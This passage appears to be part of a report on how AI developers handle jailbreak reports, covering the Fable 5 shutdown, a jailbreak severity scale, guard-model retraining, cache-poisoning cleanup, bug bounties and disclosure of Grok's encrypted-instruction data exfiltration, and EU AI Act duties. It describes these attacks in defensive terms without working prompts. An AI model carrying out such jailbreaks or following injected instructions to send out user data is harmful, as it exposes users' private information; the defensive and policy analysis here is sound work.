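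The customer therefore has to investigate and, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, staff the alert queue. This works well if a thief has stolen an employee's key, since the customer wants to catch the thief, but less well if the customer benefits from the misuse or the person reading the alerts is responsible for it. An attacker who spreads a job over several companies may also be harder to spot when each company investigates only its own alerts.

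The arrangement also has technical limits. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers who use it can't submit new batch jobs or run agents on Anthropic's hosted service. If they manage their own encryption keys, they also lose a feature that forces the newest models' answers into a fixed data format. According to the same manual, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years under any arrangement. Customers who expect nothing to leave their own storage should ask how this retention applies to them.

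While they waited for the system, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. This kept their business, but for these customers it reopened the gap the 30-day rule was meant to close.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a rival design that OpenAI previewed in August 2026. Automated systems also look for patterns across requests, but OpenAI itself receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them, including against a customer who ignores alerts. Its staff would have to do so without reading the conversation. The customer sees the full alert and can appeal by sharing the relevant content.

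### Confirming a report and judging its severity

A dispute over one report took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone until 1 July.

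*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how far apart Anthropic and the administration were. Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had only "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official blamed the company's response to the problem. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts meant for defensive work and no mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

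Anthropic then compared models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers with access to the report could repeat the test.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. It adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
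- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily others can obtain it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the first score is zero, so is the level. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but it would get a zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would probably get a zero as well.

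CNAS proposes similar criteria but wants the government to apply them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, would work with the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and rate it. The response could then range from fixing the flaw to cutting off public access. A company that rates its own failures has a reason to rate them low, and the rule against lowering a level doesn't help if the first scores are too low. The government's raters wouldn't have that incentive, but they would need to work fast because, at the most serious level, a model might have to stay offline until they finish.

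### Retraining on variants of the attack

A developer can quickly block the exact wording of a reported attack, but the attacker can then reword it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single example could teach a guard model to stop a whole class of attacks.

The researchers used six published kinds of jailbreak and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 variants of each kind, aimed at different harmful goals. They retrained Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on ordinary conversations, then set its threshold so that it refused about as much as before.

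The attack success rate, averaged over three guarded models, fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions that the guard hadn't seen. About 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard learned only from the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also learned from 1,000 variants of each kind. Automatically written text-matching rules worked well against the same kinds of attack, but their effectiveness dropped much more than the guard's against altered ones.

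The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This may be partly because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection, so the increase could be larger on other traffic. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks to evade it. Retraining also can't begin until someone notices a successful attack, so it is weak protection where one answer could do serious damage.

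Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in a similar way, by training a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only this technique, and variants may succeed more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fortune quoted a similar warning from Anthropic that users might see more false positives from its safeguards for language-model development as it adapted the classifiers to new threats.

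Retraining changes a classifier's scores, so the old threshold may no longer give the intended false positive rate. The classifier may also get worse at catching older attacks. The retest should therefore measure the false positive rate and include older attacks as well as new variants of the reported one. By the rule of three, if the classifier blocks all of about 300 independent variants, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% get through.

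### Faster measures and their side effects

Retraining takes time, and the operator may have to act within the hour. The quickest measure is to lower the threshold, which blocks more harmful and harmless exchanges alike. If this raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3% on the chatbot with ten million exchanges a day, it would block about 20,000 more harmless exchanges daily. The operator can limit these false positives by lowering the threshold only for the affected subject or action, and by setting a date to review the change. In a cascade, the second check needs extra capacity before the operator lowers the first check's threshold, because it will receive more exchanges.

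Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately strict, temporary block on almost all biology questions. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. About two months later, Anthropic relaxed the block for everyday health and clinical questions, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

If the attacker planted answers in a semantic cache, the operator has to delete them. Before deleting anything, staff should block new entries, so that the attacker can't plant the same answers again, and save a copy of the cache as evidence. Clearing the whole cache is safest, but it suddenly increases the load on everything behind it. If the cache normally answers 40% of requests, the model and the classifiers around it go from handling 60 requests in every 100 to handling all 100, an increase of 67%. If the log shows which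 account created each entry, the operator can delete far fewer entries.

Stored approvals may also depend on a check that has since failed. In the Guarded Commits design, the operator can cancel them all at once by changing the policy version, because the system reuses an approval only under the same version. Reviewers then receive many repeat requests and may start to approve them without reading them. The operator should have approvals for payments and other irreversible actions reviewed first, and keep those actions on hold until the review is complete.

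### Private reports, bounties and publication

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed biological information past the company's classifiers. Accepted testers get free access to a version of the latest model with its current safeguards, so they don't have to risk their own accounts. They also sign a confidentiality agreement that requires Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

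Private reporting gives the developer time to repair the safeguard before attackers learn the method. This matters more for language models than for much ordinary software, because the same technique may work on several companies' products and a retrained classifier may stop only some variants of the technique. Anthropic's severity scale gives a public technique the highest score for how easily attackers can obtain it.

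Keeping a bypass secret also removes much of the pressure on the developer to act. The researchers who got encrypted instructions past Grok's guardrails told its developer in June 2026. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that the attack still worked on 20 August, at least seven weeks later. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in an incident database, identifies the researchers as the firm Adversa AI and lists names, locations and chat histories among the exposed data. A complete fix may not be possible, because language models can't reliably tell a document's text from their user's instructions. But the developer could probably have limited the harm by restricting where the assistant can send data.

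Grok had a similar history. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a researcher who spent weeks in 2024 answering the developer's questions about several weaknesses. The developer closed every report as "Informational", and the researcher then published them.

Publication seems to have brought a faster response in July 2026, when a researcher revealed that the coding tool Grok Build was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. This was a data-handling fault, not a bypass. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop shortly afterwards, and the company promised to delete the data. Customers whose code contained passwords or keys may still have had to replace them, and they learned of the danger because the researcher published.

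A sensible compromise is for the researcher to report the bypass privately and agree on a deadline with the developer at the start. When the deadline passes, the researcher can publish the type of weakness, the affected versions and the measured success rate, but not the working prompt. Customers can then protect themselves, and other developers know what to test. The developer should be able to get an extension if it has contained the problem and can show progress on the repair.

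### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test those models against attacks, reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk.

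The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under attack, including against jailbreaking. The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
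|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

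These duties fall on the model's provider, not on a shop that rents the model. However, if a bypass leaks the shop's customer data, EU data-protection law generally requires the shop to tell its regulator within 72 hours.

The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so a jailbreak that a tester reports before anyone misuses it will usually fall outside the reporting deadlines, even if it works on every question in a field. The duty to reduce systemic risks still applies, but neither the Act nor the code sets a fixed deadline for repairing a jailbreak.
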